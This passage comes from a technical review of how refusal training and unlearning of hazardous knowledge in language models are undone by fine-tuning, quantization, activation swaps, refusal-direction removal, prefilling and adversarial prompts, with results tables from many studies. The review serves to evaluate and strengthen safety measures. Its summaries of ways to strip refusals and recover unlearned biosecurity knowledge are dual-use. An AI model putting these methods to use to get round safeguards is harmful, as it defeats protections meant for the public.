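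Nothing in fine-tuning trains the late layers to handle the original activations, so those layers could have restored the trained behavior or produced gibberish. Sharma and Trivedi gave six pairs of base and aligned models 100 harmful requests and moved the switch point deeper step by step. The depths below are where the refusal rate had fallen halfway from the aligned model's to the base model's.

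| Aligned model | Refusal with the base model's activations | Halfway depth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Fell almost to zero | 31% |
| Mistral-7B | Fell almost to zero | 31% |
| OLMo-2-13B | Fell by almost half | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Fell least, to its base model's high rate | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fell by almost half | 75% |
| Tülu-3-8B | Fell by almost half | 88% |

In five of the six models, at most 10% of the responses were gibberish or otherwise unusable. In Llama-2-7B, about half were unusable beyond 30% depth, so its near-zero rate is based on fewer usable responses.

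In one test on Llama-2-7B, feeding the base model's activations into the fine-tuned layers lowered refusal from 97% to 28%. Random noise of the same size left refusal at 98%, so the size of the disturbance does not explain the drop. Adding the average difference between the two models' activations also left refusal high, at 94%. For refusal to fall, the fine-tuned layers had to receive the base model's own activations for that particular request. They also had to keep receiving them during the answer, because Llama-2-7B still refused when they were supplied only for the request.

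When a behavior reverses at a given layer, training may have changed mainly the layers before that point, or it may also have changed later layers that cannot overcome the original activations, so the reversal alone does not show where the behavior is located. To distinguish the two, Sharma and Trivedi also built the opposite hybrid, with fine-tuned early layers and original late ones. In Qwen2.5-7B and Tülu-3-8B, this hybrid refused as often as the aligned model from about the depth where the first hybrid had stopped refusing, which suggests that the early layers carry refusal. For sycophancy, the opposite hybrid never reached the fine-tuned model's rate in Llama-2-7B or Tülu-3-8B.

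In one experiment, three unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B received the original model's activations partway through the forward pass. The original model scored 65.0% on WMDP's biosecurity questions.

| Unlearning method | Score after unlearning | Score with original activations | Retained effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 30.3% | 63.2% | 0.05 |
| ELM | 24.2% | 62.5% | 0.06 |
| SimNPO | 46.0% | 65.4% | −0.02 |

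But the answers may have come from the original model. To check, Sharma and Trivedi gave the original model the same questions with the options in a different order. In the RMU test, the hybrid then chose the letter that was correct in the original model's version 60.6% of the time, and the letter that was correct in its own version only 12.6% of the time. The answers did come from the original model, so high scores in this test don't show that the unlearned models had kept the knowledge.

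Better evidence of retained knowledge comes from removing one direction, computed from the unlearned model without using the original. This raised RMU's score from 31.0% to 48.9% and ELM's from 24.1% to 39.4%. Random vectors had little or no effect. The result agrees with Łucki and colleagues' finding that they could project out the disturbance RMU adds.

Inertia also isn't inevitable. Sharma and Trivedi trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse, using the same examples with either LoRA or full fine-tuning. They then built hybrids that took their first layers from the base model and the rest from the trained model. After LoRA, the hybrids began to lose refusal when the first 12 to 20 of their 32 layers came from the base model. After full fine-tuning, they began to lose it only at 30 or 31 layers, or kept refusing throughout. If inertia helps behavior return, the fully fine-tuned models should keep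 refusing longer under later training. The study didn't test this, and its hybrids provide no evidence that later training moves a model's activations back toward the original's.

### The pull of pretraining

The remaining explanation concerns the amount of data that trained a behavior. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) builds on the fact that predicting text and compressing it are the same task. A token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so a model that predicts a dataset well also compresses it well. A model of limited size must divide its capacity among the datasets it compresses, and it achieves the best overall compression by prioritizing the largest.

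They treat a model as compressing three datasets together, namely pretraining data, alignment data and a small amount of new data. Under their assumptions, adding the new data worsens the model's fit to each older dataset in inverse proportion to its size. Writing |Dᵢ| for the size of a dataset and ΔKLᵢ for the change in the divergence between the model and that dataset,

|D_pretraining| · ΔKL_pretraining ≈ |D_alignment| · ΔKL_alignment.

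If the pretraining data are 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, later fine-tuning changes the model's fit to the alignment data about 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. They call the resulting tendency to return to pretrained behavior "elasticity."

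The argument has a serious gap. It describes a model that has compressed all three datasets jointly, but developers train on them one after another, which usually gives recent data more influence than their size suggests. Under the theorem, the fit to the pretraining data also gets worse, only more slowly. This implies that alignment is easy to lose, which is a weaker claim than that models are drawn back to pretraining. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed a particular statistical distribution for the data and did not test elasticity over a full course of pretraining and alignment.

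In their first experiment, they saved three checkpoints during supervised fine-tuning and trained each one to imitate another's answers. Training toward an earlier checkpoint gave a lower loss than training toward a later one in all 27 comparisons, although in one comparison the losses were 0.1719 and 0.1721. The two directions used different target texts, so the lower loss may only mean that earlier checkpoints write answers that are easier to predict.

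The second experiment trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones, and did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe answers or positive reviews had better scores at first, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. Scores also fell faster at first for larger models and for versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. A simpler explanation for the faster fall is that a model far from the new examples has a larger loss on them and learns more from each one. That does not explain why the models that started best ended up worst. Elasticity doesn't clearly explain it either, because a shared pull toward pretraining should have made the models converge.

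Other evidence is mixed. Deeb and Roger easily recovered facts from pretraining but recovered few of the birthdays they had taught by fine-tuning, and Wen and Zhang found that original facts outlast edited ones. Both results suggest that heavily trained knowledge is more durable. But the models that Glass and colleagues had stopped from refusing went back to refusing, even though base models mostly comply with harmful requests. A single example of a refusal also reversed the effect of harmful fine-tuning in Zhang, He and colleagues' models. In both cases, the models' behavior changed to match the new data, moving away from what a base model would do.

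### Where the explanations conflict

In both the block and pathway explanations, the original capability survives. They differ on whether later training cancels the weight changes made by removal or leaves them in place. For embedded steering, the measurements favor the pathway explanation. Safety training and unlearning could work differently because they change the weights by gradient steps, which may be easier to reverse with later gradient steps.

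Finding the edit intact in the weights W doesn't show that it survived LoRA fine-tuning, because the product BA that LoRA adds may cancel it exactly. Researchers would have to examine the sum, W + BA.

A looser version of the block explanation avoids the conflict. In the 2024 experiments by Jain and colleagues, ΔW acted only on inputs whose activations looked unsafe, and successful jailbreaks produced activations that did not trigger it. Later training could have the same effect by shifting the activations that reach the block, so that it does nothing even though its weights haven't changed.

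Closeness fits either version because it concerns the size of the update needed, not which weights change. Compatible later layers could explain why a small update is enough. If the later layers still respond to the old signals as they did before, training only has to make the early layers produce similar signals, possibly by a new route. Elasticity concerns why training would favor the old behavior at all, so it could be true alongside any of the others. It has the weakest support of the five explanations because its main predictions also follow from the new data and the size of the loss.

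The answer may also depend on the method of removal. Sharma and Trivedi found that restoring just one of RMU's three edited layers brought the biosecurity score back to between 47% and 63%, whereas SimNPO's change was spread over eight to ten layers. RMU would therefore suit a direct test. Researchers could fine-tune an RMU model until the knowledge returns, measure how much of the change to the three layers remains, and repeat the training with those layers frozen. If the knowledge returned just as quickly, later training would not need to reverse RMU's change to those layers. None of these studies included that experiment.

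## Quantization after removal

Quantization changes a model without training it, by rounding every weight to one of a small number of values. It uses no new data and no objective that favors the old behavior, but it can still bring back text the model had unlearned.

### Rounding to a grid

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, divides the range of the weights into equal steps. At N bits the step is

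Δ = (w_max − w_min) / 2^N,

and each weight w becomes the whole number nearest to (w − w_min) / Δ, its level. Suppose the weights run from −0.1 to 0.1 and unlearning changes one of them from 0.030 to 0.031.

| Precision | Step | Level of 0.030 | Level of 0.031 | Values after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 0.0125 | 10.40, rounds to 10 | 10.48, rounds to 10 | 0.0250 and 0.0250 |
| 8 bits | 0.00078 | 166.40, rounds to 166 | 167.68, rounds to 168 | 0.0297 and 0.0313 |

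The edit survives 8-bit quantization but not 4-bit quantization. If quantization erases nearly all of an unlearning method's edits, the quantized unlearned model is almost the same as the quantized original, which still has the knowledge.

### Unlearned text returns at 4 bits

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested whether quantization restores unlearned knowledge. They used MUSE, a benchmark with two collections of text to forget, BBC articles (NEWS) and the Harry Potter novels (BOOKS). The six unlearning methods were gradient ascent and NPO, each used alone, with ordinary training on the retain set, or with a KL term that keeps predictions on the retain set close to the original model's. With the four methods that use the retain set, models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, which rose to 83%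 after 4-bit quantization.

The table shows how well the models could recite the novels when given the start of a passage. A score of 100 means a perfect match with the real text.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits | Retained effect at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | – |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 | – |
| Gradient ascent, retain-set training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 | 0.79 |
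| Gradient ascent, KL term | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 0.13 |
| NPO, retain-set training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 | 0.23 |
| NPO, KL term | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 | 0.19 |

Gradient ascent with the KL term left 13% of the original's score at full precision and about 89% at 4 bits. Each percentage compares the unlearned model with the original at the same precision, because quantization alone lowered the original's score to 85.3. The retained effect is therefore

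(100 − 89) / (100 − 13) = 11 / 87 = 0.13.

The retained effect would be 0.28 if calculated from the raw scores, but that would count the general damage from quantization as forgetting. Another table in the paper lists this model's full-precision score as 23.8 instead of 13.0, which would make the retained effect 0.15.

The score of 75.6 is far above that of the retrained model, which was never trained on the novels. The NEWS results are less clear. At 4 bits, the retrained model scored 18.5 and the original scored 34.2, so by this measure a model that had never seen the articles would appear to have kept 54% of the knowledge. The 83% average therefore overstates how much knowledge came back.

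Rounding also undid unlearning's side effects. The model unlearned with gradient ascent and the KL term scored 33.7 on questions about material it was supposed to keep. After rounding, it scored 51.3, close to the quantized original's 50.5, as expected if rounding returns the model to the original. On NEWS, GPTQ and AWQ, two quantization methods that use sample text to reduce rounding errors, gave almost the same results as round-to-nearest.

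### Small edits and careful unlearning

Precautions that protect a model's other abilities during unlearning also keep the weight changes small, which makes them easier for quantization to undo. MUSE uses a peak learning rate of 0.00001, while Llama 3 8B was originally trained at up to 0.0003. A retain term further discourages large changes. *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) measured the changes in Llama 2 7B after gradient ascent with retain-set training on NEWS. The weights had changed by 0.00003 on average, and 83% had not changed at all. At 4 bits, at least 99.9% of the weights rounded to the same level as in the original model.

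In Zhang and colleagues' tests, quantization did not restore what gradient ascent without a retain term had removed, but the model scored 0 on everything, including what it should have kept. In Xu, Yue and colleagues' reversibility study, the Yi-6B model that stayed at 0% accuracy after 4-bit quantization had broken down in the same way.

Recovery doesn't always happen in working models either. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) ran the same six methods on Llama 2 7B in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*. Gradient ascent with the KL term lowered recitation of the novels to 0, and it stayed at 0 at 4 bits. 4-bit quantization didn't raise the recitation score by more than half a point in any of their ordinary full fine-tuning runs. They don't report how far the weights moved, so it is unclear why their results differ from those of Zhang and colleagues.

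### What many small edits add up to

The share of weights that revert is a poor predictor of whether knowledge returns. Mishra and Mehreen found that about 99% of the weights also had the same quantized level at 8 bits as before removal, yet Zhang and colleagues saw hardly any recovery at 8 bits with the same method on the same articles.

The rounding model itself suggests an explanation, though what follows is reasoning from the model and not an experimental result. An edit smaller than the step usually vanishes, but it sometimes carries a weight across a boundary. In the 4-bit example, the same edit of 0.001 would move a weight of 0.031 from level 10 to level 11, which changes its rounded value by 0.0125. If weights lie evenly within their intervals, an edit of size δ crosses a boundary with probability δ/Δ and then changes the value by Δ. The average change is

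(δ/Δ) · Δ = δ,

exactly the original edit. In the example, 92% of the weights would revert and 8% would move by 0.0125, for an average of 0.001. A shift shared by many weights can therefore survive even though most single weights revert.

The shift survives quantization with added noise, however, because chance determines which weights cross a rounding boundary. If k weights in a sum are expected to cross, the surviving shift is k quantization steps, with random variation of about √k steps. Mishra and Mehreen's matrix-by-matrix figures imply that about 41 of 4,096 weights would cross at 8 bits, and two or three at 4 bits. The shift would then be about six times the noise at 8 bits but less than twice the noise at 4 bits, which would explain why unlearning usually survives at 8 bits and often fails at 4.

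The estimate is rough because it assumes that all the edits push the output in the same direction. Mishra and Mehreen also used one range for each matrix, whereas many quantizers use a separate range for each small group of weights, which gives finer steps. The average also differs from δ if a few very large weights stretch the range so far that most of the others fall into one interval.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, offer a different explanation. They argue that unlearning ends at a point where forgetting holds only for a narrow range of weights. For a rounding error E, the loss changes by approximately

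gᵀE + ½ EᵀHE,

where g is the gradient and H describes how sharply the loss curves. When they plotted the loss around an unlearned model along two random directions, the forget loss curved much more sharply than the retain loss.

If sharpness alone explained the recovery, random noise as large as the rounding error should also bring the text back. The plots don't show whether it would. Zhang and colleagues found that scores on retained material also moved toward those of the quantized original, which favors the rounding argument because random noise would be more likely to lower those scores.

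### Unlearning designed to survive quantization

The obvious remedy is to make larger edits in fewer places. Zhang and colleagues' version, SURE, raises the learning rate by a factor of 5 to 20 and updates only the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the forget set. Combined with gradient ascent and the KL term, SURE cut recitation of the novels after 4-bit quantization from 75.6 to 16.4, close to the retrained model's 13.6.

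SURE did less to stop the models from answering questions about the novels. For the same method, the score on those questions fell only from 34.6 to 28.4. With NPO and the KL term, it rose from 34.2 to 36.9, matching the quantized original model. The larger edits can also reduce general knowledge. With SURE, the model unlearned by gradient ascent and retain-set training fell from 6.7 to 0 on a general trivia test.

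Wang and colleagues simulate rounding during training. They round the weights that most affect the forget loss and train only the layers that matter most for forgetting. With 4-bit quantization on NEWS, their method suppressed recitation about as well as SURE and scored 1 to 6 points higher on material the model should retain. Its scores on that material were still 32 to 39, compared with 46.5 for Zhang and colleagues' quantized retrained model.

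Mishra and Mehreen instead add a loss that pushes each of the model's output scores on forget-set text at least 0.5 away from the original's. They conclude that this makes unlearning more robust, but their NEWS results don't support that conclusion. Across ten settings, recitation after 4-bit quantization scored between 24.2 and 37.0, compared with 24.4 without the added loss. The loss doesn't guarantee large weight changes, because many tiny ones can together shift an output by 0.5.

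Abitante and colleagues unlearned with LoRA at a high learning rate and merged the result into the weights before quantizing. In the best case, gradient ascent with the KL term on BOOKS, the LoRA model scored 0 at 4 bits on questions about the novels, while the model unlearned with ordinary fine-tuning scored 23.6. But the LoRA model already scored 0 at full precision, so LoRA had removed more of the knowledge before quantization. Quantization didn't restore the removed knowledge in either model, so this result isn't evidence that LoRA makes unlearning more durable.

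A developer can check before quantizing how many edits will survive. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) proposes the bin-change fraction, the share of edited weights that round to a different level than before the edit. In practice, it approximates this share by counting edits of at least half a quantization step. The count is inexact because an edit of exactly half a step changes the rounded level about half the time, and smaller edits sometimes change it too.

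*KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method with the best published results at low precision. The method selects a few layers whose MLPs seem to store facts, then trains them to move activations on the target knowledge away from their original positions. A projection similar to AlphaEdit's removes most of the part of each update that would disturb other knowledge. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions and on MMLU.

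| Model and test | Original | KUDA, 16 bits | KUDA, 8 bits | KUDA, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, biosecurity | 63.8% | 29.9% | 29.9% | 29.3% |
| Zephyr-7B, MMLU | 58.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, biosecurity | 59.6% | 29.2% | 29.4% | 25.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 63.3% | 60.6% | 59.6% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, biosecurity | 74.2% | 28.4% | 27.6% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 73.0% | 68.9% | 69.1% | 65.1% |

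The retained effect at 4 bits is slightly above 1 for all three models. Llama also lost almost 8 points on MMLU between 16 and 4 bits, so general damage may explain part of its lower biosecurity score. The comparison doesn't include quantized originals or other unlearning methods at 4 bits, so it can't show how much of that damage is normal for quantization, or whether KUDA's design makes the unlearning last. On the Harry Potter novels, recitation rose only from 0.05 to 1.56 at 4 bits, while the score on retained material fell from 62.0 to 48.0. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a similar result for another method, with recitation of the novels below 1 at 4 bits.

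### Refusals at 4 bits

Quantization can make a model refuse either less or more often. The effect is easy to miss because developers often check only whether a quantized model still writes well. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether that check is enough on 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In nine combinations, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points while answer quality stayed within two points of the original or improved. Seven of the nine were among the eleven 4-bit models made with AWQ or GPTQ. The largest drop was in Llama-3.2-1B with GPTQ, where refusals fell by 68 points while the quality score rose by 8.

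The quantization format mattered as well as the number of bits. In the same study, Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format for running models on personal computers, never changed the refusal rate by more than 3 points.

A higher compliance rate can also be an artifact of a broken model. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, found that simple 4-bit quantization raised Qwen3-1.7B's compliance with unsafe requests from 57% to 78%. But 42% of the quantized model's answers were repetitive loops, up from 3%, and it solved only 9% of a set of coding problems, down from 41%. The larger Qwen3-4B stayed coherent, and its compliance rose from 14.7% to 19.0%, a difference of 13 requests out of 300 that could be chance. Its compliance with deceptive requests rose more clearly, from 43% to 54%. When quantized with AWQ instead, Qwen3-4B complied with 11.0% of unsafe requests, fewer than before quantization.

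Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, asked whether such shifts come from quantization specifically or from any disturbance of the same size. Kaya tested three small chat models in two ways. One test forced the model to begin with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, and the other used jailbreak prompts and let the model start its own answer. The table shows the change in harmful or compliant answers at 4 bits, in percentage points.

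| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced opening | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Jailbreak prompts | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the +6.2 and the −10.3 were statistically significant. Llama also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so it hadn't become better at recognizing harm. The 8-bit versions showed no significant shift in the main tests, although the judged outcome changed on 3% to 10% of prompts in the forced-opening test. A few changed answers are therefore weak evidence of an effect.

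Kaya then took the rounding error E of each model that had shifted and built versions with weights

W + aE,

where a = 1 reproduces quantization, a = −1 reverses the error, and a = ½ or 2 changes its size. Six other versions had random or shuffled errors as large as the real one. These controls averaged a shift of only +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama. Scaling the real error changed behavior almost in proportion, and reversing it gave estimates with the opposite sign. Half of the real error already made Llama 5.8 points less compliant while barely changing its predictions on ordinary text.

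The shifts thus seem to depend on the pattern of rounding errors and not just on their size. However, there were only six controls, and the three shuffled versions of Llama averaged almost half of the real shift.

Studies of the same model disagree about how quantization affects refusals. Kadadekar found that AWQ and GPTQ each lowered Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate by more than 20 points. In Kaya's jailbreak test, AWQ had no significant effect on that model and GPTQ made it 5 points less compliant. The two studies used different prompts and different quantized copies, which helps to explain the disagreement. Neither study could predict the shifts from the refusal direction, so a developer has to test the exact copy that users will run. In Kadadekar's models, the refusal direction kept a cosine of at least 0.97 with the original model's even when refusals collapsed.

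### Steering edits

Neither Glass and colleagues nor the later quantization studies tested quantized embedded steering. The rounding model gives some reason to expect the edit itself to survive. A full projection removes everything a matrix W writes along d, which is a much larger change than typical unlearning edits. Rounding would add a random component along d, with a typical size of Δ/√12 per column. With the 4-bit step of 0.0125 from the first example, that is about 0.004, perhaps a tenth of a typical weight in that range. Refusals could still return with the edit intact, as they did in Glass and colleagues' fine-tuned models, and Kaya's results show that rounding errors can shift refusal even in unedited models.

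## Adversarial prompting and its relation to fine-tuning resistance

An adversarial prompt has to get past the suppression to work, whereas fine-tuning can weaken it. Behavior removal that resists one may therefore fail against the other.

### Reworded questions

The simplest adversarial prompts are reworded versions of the same question. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, unlearned hazardous knowledge in Zephyr-7B and Llama 3 8B with two methods, RMU and LLMU (gradient ascent combined with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on ordinary text). They then reworded the WMDP questions, for example by translating them or removing technical terms, or placed five solved questions from another subject before them (five-shot prompting). They also fine-tuned the unlearned models on general web text.

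The table gives accuracy for Llama 3 8B, using the most effective prompt on each test.

| | LLMU, biosecurity | LLMU, cybersecurity | RMU, biosecurity | RMU, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.0% | 46.6% | 71.0% | 46.6% |
| After unlearning | 3.0% | 1.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% |
| With the best prompt | 37.4% | 17.8% | 21.3% | 16.4% |
| After fine-tuning on web text | 72.7% | 47.1% | 72.0% | 46.8% |
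| Answered questions only, after unlearning | 59.4% | 51.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Answered questions only, with the best prompt | 48.6% | 46.8% | 30.4% | 27.4% |

LLMU's accuracy rose more than tenfold, but it started far below the 25% expected from guessing because the unlearned model usually gave no answer. The figures imply that it answered about 5% of the biosecurity questions at first and about 77% with the best prompt. When it answered, it was right about half the time. The model still had the knowledge, and the prompt mainly made it answer more often.

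The RMU model also answered more questions with the prompt, but only about 30% of its biosecurity answers were right either way, which is little better than guessing. These prompts recovered almost none of the knowledge that RMU had suppressed, while fine-tuning restored all of it.

Automated attacks rewrite a prompt until it works. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) had one model write and refine prompts against four versions of Llama-3.2-3B, unlearned with RMU, NPO and two relatives of NPO. The target was two fictional authors from TOFU. Between 72.8% and 84.3% of the responses leaked part of a forgotten answer, compared with 87.5% for the unprotected model. Plain questions in seven other languages produced leaks in 2.95% of cases.

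The high rates probably overstate what survived unlearning. The language model used as a judge agreed with a human check on only seven of ten responses. A prompt can also supply the answer. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) tested conversations that reintroduce the forgotten facts. In these conversations, answers from a model unlearned with SimNPO, a simplified NPO, overlapped with the true answers slightly more than the original model's did (0.544 versus 0.529).

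### Why gradient-guided search struggles against RMU

When Li and colleagues introduced RMU, they reported that it withstood an automated attack that searches for a string to add to the prompt. At each step, the attack uses the gradient to estimate which replacement token would increase the probability of the answer the attacker wants. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) explains why this search fails against RMU.

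Let eᵢ stand for the token at position i, h for the activation at the layer where RMU acts, and J for the attacker's loss. By the chain rule,

∂J/∂eᵢ = (∂h/∂eᵢ)ᵀ · ∂J/∂h.

After RMU, the activation for every hazardous token is h = c·u + ε, where c·u is RMU's fixed target and ε is a small error. Changing the token therefore hardly changes h, so the derivative of h with respect to the token is close to zero. The attack's gradient includes this derivative as a factor, so it is also close to zero and can't be used to distinguish good replacements from bad ones.

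The argument is theoretical and assumes that RMU moves every hazardous token almost exactly to its target. Even where that holds, uninformative gradients only make adversarial prompts harder to find. They don't show that the knowledge is gone, and Łucki and colleagues recovered much of it with adapted prompts.

### Eleven attacks on 65 models

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared adversarial prompts and tampering on the same models. They applied eight methods for removing biosecurity knowledge to Llama 3 8B, saved eight checkpoints for each method, and added one published model.

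Two of the methods were gradient difference and RMU. The others work as follows:

- RMU+LAT applies RMU while an adversary disturbs the model's activations.
- RepNoise pushes activations on hazardous text toward random noise.
- ELM trains the model to write like someone who lacks the knowledge.
- Representation rerouting (RR) makes activations on hazardous text perpendicular to the original ones.
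- TAR trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks.
- PB&J projects out directions that matter for hazardous text and little else.

The five prompt attacks were two gradient-guided searches, a search that favors natural-sounding text, prompts written by another model, and a prompt written by hand. The six tampering attacks disturbed the input vectors or a layer's activations, deleted unimportant weights (pruning), or fine-tuned the model in one of three ways. Each attack had to work for every question, which made it harder for an attack to contain the answers to individual questions.

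The table shows biosecurity accuracy for the best checkpoint of each method. The original model had an accuracy of 0.70 and a fluency score of 0.78, where fluency is rated from 0 to 1.

| Method | Unlearned | Best prompt | Best tampering | Retained, prompt | Retained, tampering | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
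| RMU+LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.76 |
| RR | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.76 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.78 |

The retained effect averaged 0.90 under the best prompt and, for the seven methods other than TAR, 0.12 under the best tampering attack. TAR resisted both but left a model that could barely write fluently, so its durability has little practical value.

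A single fine-tuning update on general biology text raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning reversed unlearning within 16 updates, although their list of experiments includes runs of up to 50 updates.

### How well one attack predicts another

Che and colleagues also asked whether each of the 11 attacks exposes a different weakness. They recorded how much each attack raised each model's score, then used principal component analysis, which looks for a few combined scores that reproduce most of the variation in the data. Three combined scores accounted for 89% of the variation, from which they infer that the attacks exploit related mechanisms.

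The choice of attacks explains part of this result. The success rates of the prompt attacks correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, so these attacks are almost equivalent to a single attack. The tampering attacks generally correlated less, both with one another and with the prompt attacks. The most important combined score separated the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology text from all the other attacks, which suggests that resistance to such fine-tuning is largely separate from resistance to the other attacks.

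Fine-tuning still gave a cautious estimate of what prompts could do. The better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt on 64 of the 65 models, and a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 models. In the talk *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper (2025) recommends such tests even for closed models, whose users can't change the weights.

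However, an estimate that is high for nearly every model can't show which ones resist prompts. Tampering reversed almost all of the removal in both ELM and RR, but the best prompt raised ELM's accuracy by 14 points and RR's by only 2. Milder tampering, by pruning or by fine-tuning on unrelated text, was more useful for telling models apart. The effects of both methods correlated with the success of prompts, including the institute's.

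In a regression that used three attacks to predict the strongest prompt attack, allowing tampering attacks among the three raised the share of variance explained from 0.77 to 0.82. It did not consistently improve predictions of the average prompt attack. Most of the 65 models are checkpoints from the same eight training runs, so they are not fully independent.

### Models hardened against harmful fine-tuning

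Tests of the reverse case start from models trained to resist fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, studied two such defenses, TAR and SEAM. SEAM causes harmful fine-tuning to damage the model's general abilities. Both defenses rest on the assumption that an attacker must teach the model harmful behavior. But a pretrained model already has much of the relevant knowledge, so the attacker may only need to stop it from refusing.

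Kuo and colleagues used two attacks that need no training. One projects the refusal direction out of the weights. The other, prefilling, supplies a compliant opening for the answer and so exploits shallow alignment. Kuo and colleagues report that success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, defense and benchmark. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on two of the benchmarks:

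| Benchmark and defense | No attack | Prefilling | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, ordinary safety training | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| BeaverTails, SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| BeaverTails, TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |
| AdvBench, ordinary safety training | 5% | 10% | 97% |
| AdvBench, SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| AdvBench, TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% |

Most of the increase came from the weight edit. Prefilling added less than 10 points on models of this size, so the study is weak evidence that fine-tuning defenses leave models vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

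The headline rates also allow the attacker many attempts, because a request counted as answered if any of 96 edited versions answered it. With one version chosen in advance, the BeaverTails rate was 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR, which is almost the same as TAR's rate without an attack. On a third benchmark, HarmBench, the TAR model gave harmful answers 29% of the time before any attack, so "below 10%" isn't accurate in every case.

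A separate experiment compared the weight edit with fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the harmful answer rate on BeaverTails was 76.6% for the ordinary model, 73.4% for SEAM and 50.4% for TAR. SEAM therefore gave almost no protection against fine-tuning, the kind of attack it was built to resist. The weight edit, which removes the direction, produced higher rates of 99.0%, 98.0% and 83.0% for the same three models.

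Kuo and colleagues then trained the ordinary model to withstand the removal of its refusal direction. This lowered the success rate of that attack from 99.0% to 65.0% but left the success rate of fine-tuning at 76.8%. Combining this training with TAR lowered both rates, to 67.0% for removing the refusal direction and 43.0% for fine-tuning.

### Four combinations of resistance

The cases below show how the two kinds of resistance combine.

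| | Fine-tuning brings the behavior back | Fine-tuning does not bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts bring it back | LLMU on Llama 3 8B | No clear case for fine-tuning aimed at recovery. Qwen3-8B comes close under harmless fine-tuning. |
| Prompts do not bring it back | RR on Llama 3 8B | NULLs, a specially pretrained model with 1 billion weights |

Qwen3-8B comes closest to filling the upper right cell. In Bach and colleagues' tests, it gave in to forced openings but kept most of its refusals after harmless fine-tuning, though that training wasn't meant to remove them.

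O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained models on data filtered to exclude texts about dangerous biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such texts but could still use the information when a prompt supplied it. The prompt adds knowledge the model lacks rather than recovering it, so this doesn't count as a failure of the removal.

The cell for models that resist fine-tuning but not adversarial prompting may be empty because if a prompt can draw out a behavior, the weights still support it, and fine-tuning can usually teach the model to behave that way without the prompt. A defense such as TAR could be an exception, because it obstructs training and may leave the knowledge in place.

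The lower right cell contains a model designed from the start so that knowledge could be removed from it. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, assigned each source of training text its own subset of neurons, which came to store the information found only in that source. They then switched off the subset for the Harry Potter books. Optimized prompts drew out about as much of the text as they did from a model trained without the books. Fine-tuning on some of the text improved predictions of the rest no faster than it did in that comparison model. By contrast, fine-tuning reversed unlearning by NPO in a standard model within 10 steps. The neuron-subset method can't be applied to an existing model, because the developer must define the sources before pretraining.

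### What a passed prompt test shows

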